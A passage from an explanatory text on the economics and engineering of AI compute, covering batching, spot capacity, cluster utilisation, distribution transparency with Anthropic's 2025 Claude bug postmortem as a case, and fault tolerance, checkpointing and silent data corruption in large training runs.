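Answers also differ in length, so an accelerator that had to finish a whole batch before starting the next would spend much of its time on the few longest answers. In continuous batching, the software replaces finished requests with waiting ones after each token. Some systems also use this method to absorb sudden traffic. *TokenScale* (2025) uses one such system for comparison. That system normally keeps separate accelerators for reading questions and writing answers, but can switch some to doing both when requests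 surge.

Batching saves money even when demand is perfectly steady, which statistical multiplexing does not, because all the users share the cost of reading the weights. The AI developer gets most of this saving because it brings the users together. A company that rents an accelerator to run an open model for a handful of employees bears almost the full cost of each reading, however well the cloud provider fills its data centres. This is a strong reason to buy answers from a busy service instead of renting the machine.

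Demand still follows a daily cycle because people in one country sleep at about the same time. Even a developer with hundreds of millions of users has low demand at night in each region. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts requests and shifts requests and copies of the model between regions. The system needed 25% fewer accelerator-hours on a week's record of more than 10 million real requests.

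### Spot capacity and reservations

Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud*, argued that because providers cannot build data centres quickly, they should vary their prices to fit demand to existing capacity. In practice, providers mostly keep the ordinary hourly price fixed for long periods, as SemiAnalysis found for accelerators, and sell their remaining capacity in other ways.

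Spot capacity is usually cheaper than ordinary capacity, but the provider can take it back at short notice. It suits work that can wait, such as testing a model or producing data overnight. At Alibaba, departments can lend out accelerators they have reserved but do not currently need, in return for a rebate. The scheduler assigns these to low-priority jobs. When the owner wants an accelerator back, the system signals the borrower's program to stop and gives it 60 seconds to save its work, which takes 13 seconds on average.

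An interrupted job loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint, when it saved its state. Li and colleagues measure this loss as the number of accelerators multiplied by the time since the checkpoint. A job on eight accelerators that saved its state half an hour ago would lose four accelerator-hours, while one that saved five minutes ago would lose two-thirds of an accelerator-hour, so the scheduler would stop the second job first. With spot jobs, the share of accelerators allocated to jobs rose from 68% to 93%.

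Providers sell the remainder in advance through long reservations. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers dominate contracts of four and five years, often for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 accelerators or more. The provider can borrow against such a contract to pay for the building and the chips, and the customer is guaranteed the machines. A customer who only fears rising prices might prefer futures on rental prices, if accelerator-hours are interchangeable. But a long reservation also moves the risk of idle machines from the provider to the customer. The provider has sold all of its capacity, so it has no financial reason to care whether anyone uses it.

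### How busy the machines are

Utilisation figures for accelerators range from 5% to over 90%, mostly because they measure different things. Allocation, the share of machines that some customer or job holds, gives the highest figures. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which an accelerator is running anything at all, so an A100 can show 100% utilisation when a program uses only one of its 108 processors. A stricter measure counts how many processors are active. Even active processors may be doing much less arithmetic than they could, and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a measure meant to capture this. The paper compares it with the figures reported by the software of 608 training jobs on H100s, and in two cases the comparison exposed errors in how that software counted its arithmetic.

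Shared clusters do badly by the stricter count of active processors. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 accelerators at a university every tenth of a second for ten days in the autumn of 2024. On average, 29% of the processors and 16% of the memory were in use. Yet the median job that needed one accelerator waited almost two hours, and the median job that needed several waited two days. Jobs waited while capacity sat idle because each job got whole accelerators to itself, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of the processors they held. Users also had to estimate beforehand how long their jobs would run, and only about a fifth were right to within a factor of two, so the scheduler relied on bad estimates.

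Accelerators reserved for interactive work sit idle even more. Programmers write and run code piece by piece in documents called *notebooks*, and they spend most of their time there thinking. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that accelerators reserved for notebooks were idle over 81% of the time.

Alibaba's commercial services used their capacity no better than the university did. For programs that answer users' requests, the median use of processors was 6%. Generative AI services used 94% of the accelerators' memory but only 5% of their processors. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' need for memory. Another likely reason is that such software often reserves most of the memory when it starts, even if few requests arrive. Older kinds of model, such as those that recommend products, used only 20% of the memory, so in principle they could run on the same accelerators as the generative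 ones. In 2010, Microsoft recommended mixing programs with different needs in this way, but Alibaba's departments rarely do it because programs on the same accelerator slow each other down and users notice the delay.

Alibaba's 93% overstates how much work the cluster was doing. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined 40 million job records from the same cluster and found that 52.7% of the jobs never became ready to run, although they had been given a machine with enough accelerators. Among the low-priority jobs, which raised the share from 68% to 93%, only 44% became ready. Many of the jobs were short and small, so these figures don't show that half of the capacity was wasted, but they do show that a cluster can be nearly full while many of its jobs do no work.

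Zhang and Liao also cite a survey of more than 23,000 clusters by the software company Cast AI, which found an average utilisation of 5%, and an academic review that puts utilisation at 25% to 50% in large companies' clusters. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud costs, so it has an interest in a low figure. But all of these numbers are well below the simple formula's 77% and Microsoft's 90%. The formula assumes that a machine is free for others as soon as its holder stops using it, which is not the case on most clusters.

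### Reservations in a shortage

The saving from pooling depends on customers giving machines back. In a shortage they have good reason to keep them, and critics of the utility comparison can cite the spring of 2026 as an example. SemiAnalysis, which also helps customers find accelerators, reported that ordinary hourly capacity had sold out for every type of accelerator and that customers would not release theirs even though prices had risen. Half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. AI developers renewed contracts for old chips, some customers sublet parts of their clusters, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

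Hoarding of this kind is rational for each customer. Suppose that keeping an idle accelerator costs $3 an hour, and that lacking one when users arrive would cost $20 in lost sales. Keeping it pays if the chance of not finding another is above 15%. But each customer who keeps a machine leaves fewer for the others and raises that chance for them, much as in a run on a bank. If all 100 customers in the earlier example end up holding enough for their own peaks, they hold 4,000 machines, as many as they would without pooling.

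It is hard to tell how far this has gone. SemiAnalysis tracked prices and availability, which don't show whether reserved machines sit idle. Demand from AI developers was rising so fast that they probably used much of what they reserved. The clearest evidence of idle reservations comes from Alibaba, where users told Li and colleagues that they routinely reserve extra accelerators for daily peaks, breakdowns and special events, a practice the researchers call defensive reservation.

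Alibaba has also come closest to a remedy. Around midnight its departments lend out as much as 10,000 accelerator-hours, and spot jobs use 90% of what they lend. The departments are willing to lend because they are sure of getting the machines back within about a minute. Handing out machines more strictly may also help. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that average utilisation on a network of shared research computers in the United States rose from 21% to 31% after the operators introduced reservations for A100s, though growing demand may explain part of the rise.

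Alibaba's departments belong to one company, which can set the rebate and decide who has priority. Customers of a public cloud are often competitors, and an AI developer that lends its accelerators overnight may be helping a rival train a model. It would also have to trust the provider to stop the rival's job on time.

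## Transparency: hiding where and how a computation runs

Pooling works only if customers don't mind which machine they get. If a program depended on one particular server, the provider could not move it or give the server to someone else. Cloud providers therefore hide the individual machines from customers, which engineers call distribution transparency. The term means nearly the opposite of transparency in everyday speech, because people can use a transparent computer system without noticing how it works.

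### What a system hides, and from whom

The standard definition comes from the reference model for open distributed processing, an international standard published in 1995, with a new edition in 2009 (ITU, *Information technology*, 2009). Its clause *Properties of systems and objects* defines distribution transparency as hiding the potential behaviour of some parts of a distributed system "from a particular user". Users can be people at a keyboard or programmers who build on the system, so the same service can be transparent to one user and not to another. The woman in Lyon sees only a chatbot. The AI developer sees the virtual machines it rents, but usually not the physical servers they run on. The cloud provider sees the servers too.

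The clause *Framework* distinguishes eight kinds of transparency. The examples in the table come from today's cloud.

| Kind | What it hides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Differences in how machines represent data and call one another | Programs in any language can use a storage service through the same web requests |
| Location | Where something is | A customer opens a file by name, without knowing which building holds it |
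| Migration | From a program, that the system can move it | A virtual machine keeps running while the provider moves it off a server due for repair |
| Relocation | From other programs, that something they are connected to has moved | An application keeps its connection to a database that has changed servers |
| Replication | That several copies do one job | Any of hundreds of copies of an AI model may answer a question |
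| Failure | That a part has failed and recovered | A managed database switches to a standby copy |
| Persistence | That the system switches programs off and on again | A program that nobody uses at night starts again at the first request |
| Transaction | The coordination that keeps results consistent | A payment between accounts on two machines happens completely or not at all |

Replication transparency requires the copies to be "mutually behaviourally compatible", so that one can replace another without users noticing. If the copies behave differently, the system hides something that matters to its users.

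Designers can choose which kinds of transparency to provide, and the standard allows a contract to specify both that choice and the permitted locations. For example, a hospital that has to keep its records in Germany can choose a region in Frankfurt and leave the other details hidden.

### How providers hide the machines

The hypervisor, the lowest layer of this machinery, is software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. Each virtual machine runs its own operating system and has a processor, memory and disk that look the same on any server, even if the disk is on another server. Containers are lighter because many share one operating system, which shows each container only its own files and programs. A container includes the software libraries its program needs, so it can start within seconds on any suitable machine.

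A hypervisor can move a running virtual machine to another server. Suppose the machine has 64 gigabytes of memory, the network carries 3 gigabytes a second, and the program changes 0.3 gigabytes of its memory a second. Copying the memory takes 21 seconds, during which the program changes 6.4 gigabytes. The hypervisor copies those again in 2.1 seconds, while the program changes another 0.64 gigabytes. Each round is a tenth as long as the last. After three rounds, the hypervisor pauses the program for about 20 milliseconds, copies what is left and starts the program on the new server. This fails if the program changes its memory faster than the network can carry it. Accelerators can easily change memory that fast, which is one reason providers usually stop machines with accelerators for repairs instead of moving them.

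A scheduler decides where each workload runs. It rules out machines that lack enough free memory or the right kind of accelerator, ranks the others and picks one. If a machine stops reporting, the scheduler starts that machine's containers elsewhere.

Because machines are added and removed, other programs need a name that stays the same. The app in Lyon stores only the name of the AI developer's service. The domain name system, the internet's directory, translates this name into the numerical address of a load balancer, which keeps a list of working servers. The load balancer sends each server a small test request every few seconds and removes from the list those that repeatedly fail to respond. The test usually shows that a server responds but provides little evidence about the quality of its answers.

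### What an inspector would miss

Someone investigating what a program did would want to know which machine it ran on, where that machine was, what software it had and what had changed since. Transparency hides these details from the customer, which makes the cloud convenient but also hard to inspect from outside.

Most of the information still exists, because the control plane needs it to run the service. An inspector can ask the provider for its logs, but has to trust that they are complete and correct. Other evidence disappears. When a scheduler removes a container, it normally deletes the files inside, and the same server may be running another customer's work within minutes.

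The problem is smaller for training than for inference. A developer training a large AI model has to know a good deal about the machines it uses, including where they sit on the network, because one slow accelerator can delay all the others. The developer therefore gives up much of the transparency that the cloud offers, while a person who asks a chatbot a question gets all of it.

### Waldo's objection

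*A Note on Distributed Computing*, by four Sun Microsystems engineers (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994), criticised programming systems that made a request to a machine on another continent look the same as a request within one program. Programmers were supposed to write an application first, decide later where its parts should run, and deal with network failures last. The paper names four differences between local and remote computing that make this approach a mistake.

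The most obvious difference between local and remote requests is latency, or delay. When Waldo and colleagues wrote, a remote request took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one. They considered this the least fundamental difference because faster hardware and better tools might one day make it unimportant.

The second difference is memory access. Programs find data through pointers, which hold memory addresses, and an address from one machine won't locate the same data on another. A system could hide this difference, but only by controlling all access to memory. If it hid the difference only partly, programmers would trust it and make mistakes.

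Waldo and colleagues doubted that a system could hide the other two, partial failure and concurrency, even in principle. A local program either fails as a whole or has an operating system that can detect which part failed. A program that gets no reply from another machine cannot determine whether the request was lost, the machine crashed before or after doing the work, or only the reply was lost. Concurrency means that requests from many machines arrive at the same time and in any order, with no shared operating system to order them.

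Their example is a program that puts jobs in a queue on another machine. The program crashes whenever the queue is slow to respond, so the programmer makes it retry each request until it succeeds. Some jobs then run three or four times, because the queue had accepted the first request and only the reply was late. The queue cannot tell a repeated request from a second, identical job unless each request has its own number. The standard interface had no place for that number, so a better queue would not help.

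They found the same weakness in NFS, Sun's own system for using files on another computer as if they were local. An administrator could set NFS to report an error when the file server failed, but most programs did not expect such errors and could damage their files. Most administrators instead made programs wait until the server returned, so one crash could freeze many workstations, including some that seemed to have nothing to do with that server.

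Engineers have since accepted most of this. Cloud services return explicit errors, and their customers write programs that set time limits and retry. Many payment services accept a unique number with each request, a safeguard the queue lacked, so that a repeated request charges the customer only once. Programs send each other copies of data instead of pointers, and many databases can refuse a change if someone else has altered the record in the meantime.

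Cloud providers still hide the network from programs. Virtual machines routinely use network disks that look local, and if such a disk becomes unreachable, the program often hangs, much as it did with NFS. Waldo and colleagues thought that NFS could work only for fairly small groups of machines that were close together and had a central administrator. The machines in a cloud data centre are close together and centrally administered, but the group has turned out not to need to be small.

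### The end-to-end argument

Even if a system hides failures well, its users may still need to check the result. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that a network cannot provide some functions completely and correctly without help from the applications at the two ends of a connection, though it can provide a partial version that improves performance.

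Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The first disk may return wrong data, software may make a mistake while copying, a processor or its memory may have a brief fault, the network may lose or change part of the file, and either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these five threats. The application can deal with all of them by storing a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to the first computer, which compares the two numbers. If they differ, the application copies the file again.

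One network at MIT checked data for errors on each link between gateways, the computers that joined local networks, but not while the data was in a gateway's memory. One gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers assumed that the network was reliable and repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through it. By the time they noticed the errors, some files were corrupt, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

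Reliability in the network is still useful under this argument. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives intact 37% of the time, but a file of 1,000 messages arrives intact only about once in 23,000 attempts. An application that could only resend the whole file would almost never finish sending the larger one. Saltzer and colleagues concluded that the network should be reliable enough to make retries rare, and no more reliable than is worth the effort.

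The internet largely follows this advice. Its routers may drop data, and software on the computers at either end detects the loss and has the missing pieces sent again. Cloud storage services let customers send a checksum with a file, and the service rejects the file if the two do not match. Moors, in *A Critical Review of "End-to-End Arguments in System Design"*, lists developments that challenge the argument, including firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, and caches, which answer from stored copies. Both work in the middle of the network. Moors also stresses trust as a criterion for deciding where a function belongs. A customer who trusts the provider can leave more of the checking to it.

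Checking a computation is harder than checking a file because there is usually no original to compare the result with. The woman in Lyon, for example, had no correct answer to check the reply against, since she asked her question to find one.

### Claude on three kinds of hardware

Anthropic runs its AI model, Claude, on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic wants the hardware to be transparent to users, who should get equally good answers from all three. The hardware was hidden well enough that the programmer Simon Willison, as he wrote in his blog post *17th September 2025* (2025), had not appreciated how much complexity this mixture added until he read Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The postmortem explains how three bugs made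 some answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to the load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The peak was 0.18% for customers who used the model through Amazon's cloud and below 0.0004% for those who used it through Google's.

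About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even a low error rate can affect many users. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having it happen at least once. The actual errors were not independent, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got many bad answers in a row while others got none.

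The second bug was a wrong setting on TPU servers, introduced on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code. It affected the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was in the compiler that translates programs into instructions for the TPU. To choose the next token, Claude's software first picks out the most probable candidates. Part of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used more precise 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.4103 and 0.4100, for example, are the same number in the 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit one. The two parts could therefore rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out altogether. Engineers had worked around one symptom in December 2024. In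 late August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model settings, so whether someone got a bad answer could depend on how many other people were using the machine. The same question might get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. The fault could also appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

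Anthropic published shares of requests only for the routing bug, so the extent of the other two is unknown.

### Why it took so long to notice

Users saw different symptoms depending on the model, platform and day, and could not tell which servers they had reached. Their reports seemed to contradict one another. Complaints increased on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

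Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. At the original rate, even a 1,000-question test on the live service would have shown little, because only about eight questions would have reached a wrong server. If half of those answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by 1.3 points. At the peak rate of 16%, the same test would have shown a fall of 8 points. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems, which should catch a fault of that size.

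Privacy rules also slowed the engineers down by limiting their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The engineers could therefore see few of the bad answers, and the users who received them could not see the servers. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. As with the gateway at MIT, people at the ends of the system found faults that the checks in the middle had missed.

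The load balancers could not have helped, since the faulty servers were responding normally. A different fault in January 2026 was much easier to see than the routing bug of 2025, which had lasted a month. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that mismatched settings made the load balancing overload some servers, and that users got error messages for about two hours in total.

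Some engineers drew harsher conclusions. Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, said the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so it could not have raised an alarm automatically. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the freedom to use three kinds of hardware was worth the drawbacks for Anthropic's customers. It may well be when accelerators are scarce, but each additional kind of hardware adds another way for copies of the model to differ.

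Users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a weaker model when demand was high. Anthropic denied ever doing so. Users could not check the denial because they had no way to verify which model had answered, and a server bug can produce the same bad answers as a deliberate switch to a weaker model.

The same dispute returned in the spring of 2026, over changes to Claude Code rather than to the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in March to shorten long waits, and told users so in the program. Later that month, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short made Claude's programming worse. Neither tests nor staff using the tool reproduced the problems at first,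 partly because an unrelated change hid the deletion bug in most staff sessions. Anthropic again credited users' reports with making the fixes possible.

A user quoted in Fortune (2026) welcomed the explanation but did not trust that Anthropic had solved all the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), Reddit users complained that Claude Code also passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs showed this. One of them was more worried about automated work, because a person at the keyboard notices when the quality drops and can correct course.

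## Fault tolerance: reliable service from unreliable parts

The owner of a single computer that fails once in three years on average can repair it when it breaks. A cloud provider with 50,000 such computers has about 46 failures a day, and buying better ones would reduce that number but not eliminate it. Large operators therefore expect parts to fail constantly and write software that keeps services running when they do. They need this software to hide failures from their customers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has long built dependable services from ordinary mass-produced components.

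This approach works very well for databases and chatbots but much less well for training large AI models, because training requires thousands of accelerators to run at the same time.

### Availability and spare copies

Availability is the share of time in which a system works. It depends on the mean time between failures, which is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and on how long a repair takes:

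availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A server that runs for 990 hours on average and then needs 10 hours of repair has an availability of 99%. It is out of service for about 88 hours a year.

Redundancy means having more parts than the work needs, and failover means switching to a spare when a part fails. Suppose a service has *n* copies, or replicas, each with availability *a*, and they fail independently. The chance that all of them are down at once is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. If one working replica is enough, the availability of the service is

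1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

Two servers that are each available 99% of the time together give 99.99% availability, or 53 minutes of downtime a year. For a single server to match this, engineers would have to repair it in six minutes instead of ten hours.

The formula assumes that failover takes no time. If it takes a minute and the active server fails nine times a year, that adds nine minutes of downtime a year. The formula also assumes that no single event disables several replicas, which is often false.

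Fault tolerance works fairly well for answering questions with a finished AI model, because the weights do not change and any copy can take over from any other. If a server fails, a user may lose one answer and can ask again.

### How replicas agree

Databases are harder because their contents change. If one replica records a withdrawal from a bank account and then fails, another may let the customer spend the same money again. Consensus algorithms prevent this by accepting a change only when a majority of the replicas has stored it. The classic one is Paxos, which Leslie Lamport devised in the late 1980s. Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout later designed Raft to be easier to understand. With five replicas, Raft works like this:

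1. The replicas elect a leader. A replica that has heard from no leader for a short, random time starts a new numbered term and asks the others for their votes. Each replica has one vote per term, so at most one candidate can get the three it needs.
2. Every change goes to the leader, which adds it to a numbered log and sends it to the other four.
3. Once three replicas have stored the change, counting the leader, it is final. The leader carries it out and confirms it to the customer.
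4. If the leader fails, the others elect a new one. They refuse to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own.
5. If the old leader returns, it finds the higher term number, gives up its role and replaces any conflicting entries in its log with the new leader's.

This works because any two groups of three replicas out of five share at least one member. So at least one of the replicas that elect the new leader has stored the latest final change, and that replica will not vote for a candidate that lacks the change. If a network fault cuts off two replicas from the other three, those two cannot make any change final, so they reject customers' requests.

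Needing a majority lowers availability, as the table shows for replicas that each work 99% of the time.

| Replicas | Downtime a year if one is enough | Downtime a year if a majority must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | 3 milliseconds | 5 minutes |

Both algorithms assume that a faulty replica stops or stays silent. They give no protection against one that keeps running and stores wrong data.

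### Why training is different

In synchronous training, the usual method, each accelerator uses its share of the data to calculate gradients, which indicate how the weights should change. The accelerators then combine their gradients, update the weights and begin the next step together, so if one stops, all the others have to wait. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's largest clusters.

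The availability of the whole job is then *a*ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows. If 16,384 accelerators are each available 99.99% of the time, all of them work at once only 19% of the time. The time between failures also shrinks. An accelerator with a mean time between failures of 50,000 hours runs for almost six years on average, but among 16,384 of them one fails about every three hours.

Meta's record from training Llama 3 fits this almost exactly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Accelerator faults caused 58.7% of these, or about one per 86,000 hours of accelerator use. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a similar rate for most commodity GPUs, one fault per 80,000 to 100,000 hours.

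*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and other later papers say that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That number comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, or about one every four hours.

Other jobs have had very different failure rates. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on only 1,024 accelerators. The table compares these figures with newer ones from Meta and from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The ByteDance row leaves out deliberate restarts by engineers, and the row for Meta's 32,000 accelerators assumes eight per server.

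| Training job | Accelerators | Time between interruptions | Accelerator-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| ByteDance, in Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 14 hours | 130,000 |
| Meta, in Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta, estimate by the same group | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

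The last two rows imply different failure rates per accelerator. At the rate of the 32,000-accelerator job, a job on 100,000 accelerators would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, not every 18. Larger clusters may have extra problems because they need more network equipment and spread over several buildings. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between an accelerator and a network switch lasted five years on average, link failures alone would stop a 100,000-accelerator job within half an hour.

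### Checkpoints and Young's formula

After a failure, a training job goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. More frequent checkpoints leave less work to repeat but take more time to save. Young's 1974 paper, *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, approximates the interval that best balances the two.

Let *S* be the time needed to save, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share *S*/*T* of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it costs *T*/2 of repeated work, once in every *M*. The total share of time lost is about

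*S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*SM*)

The loss is then √(2*S*/*M*). *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) extends this classical result to systems with several kinds of checkpoint.

Young's example was an IBM 360/50 that needed 15 seconds to save and ran for 14.72 hours between failures, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. He assumed failures were random, though he knew they cluster in practice, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed ...".

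If saving a job's progress takes a minute and failures come every three hours, the job should save every 19 minutes and will lose about 10% of its time. If failures come every half hour, it should save about every 8 minutes and will lose 26%.

These losses do not include the time needed to restart. At one failure every half hour, a ten-minute restart takes another third of the time, more than saving and repeated work together, and saving more often does little to reduce it. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015) describes a refinement by Daly that adds the restart time to *M* in Young's formula. In this example, it lengthens the interval between saves only from 7.7 to 8.9 minutes.

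Operators have therefore tried to speed up both steps. Wan and colleagues describe a system that saves after every training step. It copies the state into the server's ordinary memory while training continues, and sends backups to machines that are unlikely to fail at the same time. In a test on 2,048 accelerators, each save held up training for 0.04 seconds, compared with 6.8 seconds for a standard tool.

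ByteDance keeps a few spare machines ready with the software already running so that jobs can restart quickly. A job on 1,024 machines might have four spares. In tests, this made reassigning machines about 11 times faster. When the system cannot tell which machine is at fault, it may remove a whole group of eight, because thousands of accelerators would sit idle during an exact diagnosis. Usually only one or two of the eight are faulty. A three-month job on 9,600 accelerators spent up to 97% of its time on useful training, compared with just over 90% for Llama 3.

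Google keeps larger spares, in blocks of 64 TPUs. Its Ironwood supercomputer has 144 of these blocks, or 9,216 TPUs, and optical switches with tiny movable mirrors can connect any block in place of any other. Four jobs of 2,048 TPUs each need 128 blocks, which leaves 16 spare. Each server controls four TPUs, so the supercomputer has 2,304 servers. If each server is available 99.9% of the time, all of them work at once only 10% of the time, but on average only two or three blocks are out of action.

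### Carrying on without a full restart

Large training jobs usually keep several replicas of the model anyway, each on its own group of accelerators with its own share of the data. When one group fails, each of the others still has a full copy of the weights, so in principle they can continue.

Google used this method when it trained Gemini 2.5 on several clusters of 8,960 TPUs each. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that after a local failure the system regrouped and continued with fewer chips, at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, while waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. Over the run, the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time was spent regrouping, and the other half was lost to rare cases in which the method failed. Jouppi and colleagues give 97% on a similar measure for the first Gemini model,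 which Google trained at a smaller scale. The new method has therefore mostly kept efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar method on 98,000 accelerators, divided into 12 replicas. A full restart at that scale takes about ten minutes, partly because the accelerators need 200 seconds to set up their connections, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 accelerators. With this method, the replicas use a consensus service to agree on which of them are healthy, and the healthy ones continue training. A returning replica copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step, it sends a gradient of zero, receives the combined gradient from the others and updates its weights as they do. All replicas are then in the same state, and the others have not had to wait for the returning one to repeat the work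 it missed.

When the researchers shut down one replica, the whole job stalled for about three minutes, and then for another 100 seconds when the replica came back. A bug caused 45 seconds of the total, and software that prevents sudden changes in power use caused another 45. The researchers have a remedy for both and expect the total to fall to about three minutes. They calculate that, with a failure every 18 minutes, the share of useful training time would then be 80%, compared with 44% for a full restart. With the stall they measured, it would be 72%. With a failure every 50 minutes, a full restart would allow 80% and the new method about 93%.

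Losing replicas also changes how much data the model learns from in each step, which might make the model worse. Salpekar and colleagues found no lasting effect in tests with small models on 256 accelerators, even when three replicas were missing for 4,000 steps. Nobody has compared full-size runs, which would be extremely expensive.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides training among eight groups that exchange about a hundredth as much data. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds. Training still ran at 88% of its failure-free rate, whereas synchronous training with full restarts would make no progress under such conditions. The model was small, with 5 billion weights.

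### Silent data corruption

All these methods take effect when something stops or reports an error. A faulty chip may instead keep running and return wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. In training, a wrong number from one accelerator enters the combined gradient and can reach all the other accelerators within a step.

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected this to affect its training every week or two. ByteDance's measurements agree. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector during 35 million hours of accelerator use and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty accelerators. At this rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators has an incident about every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 has more than one a day.

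The detector uses a simple property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. To check a product of two matrices, **AB**, it adds up each row of the result. It also adds up each row of **B** and multiplies **A** by those sums, which should give the same numbers. For example:

- If **A** has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and **B** has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Its row sums are 41 and 93.
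- The row sums of **B** are 11 and 15. Multiplying **A** by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
- If a faulty chip returned 51 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 94 and the error would show.

For large matrices, checking a product takes far less work than multiplying again. Rounding also causes small differences, so the system treats a mismatch only as a possible error and repeats the calculation when the accelerator is briefly idle. The checks slowed training by 0.86%.

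Without such a detector, engineers can easily mistake a faulty chip for a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at ByteDance that engineers ran ten times from the same checkpoint. In the first two runs the loss, a measure of the model's errors, jumped. The next two runs were normal, and then the jumps returned at different steps. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same step each time.

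Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective accelerators from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the cases, while 40% appeared about a year after deployment, probably because of wear. Some chips produced errors only in certain operations or with numbers of a certain size. Memory checks, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

ByteDance's papers give different figures for how well standard tests detect defective accelerators. Zheng and colleagues write that such tests miss more than 60% of them, while Lei and Wan and their colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds about 70%. They may have used different tests, and either figure could be far off because there are so few known cases. The true rate of corruption is also unknown, because unnoticed errors can't be counted. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, calls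 measuring it "a contradiction in terms".

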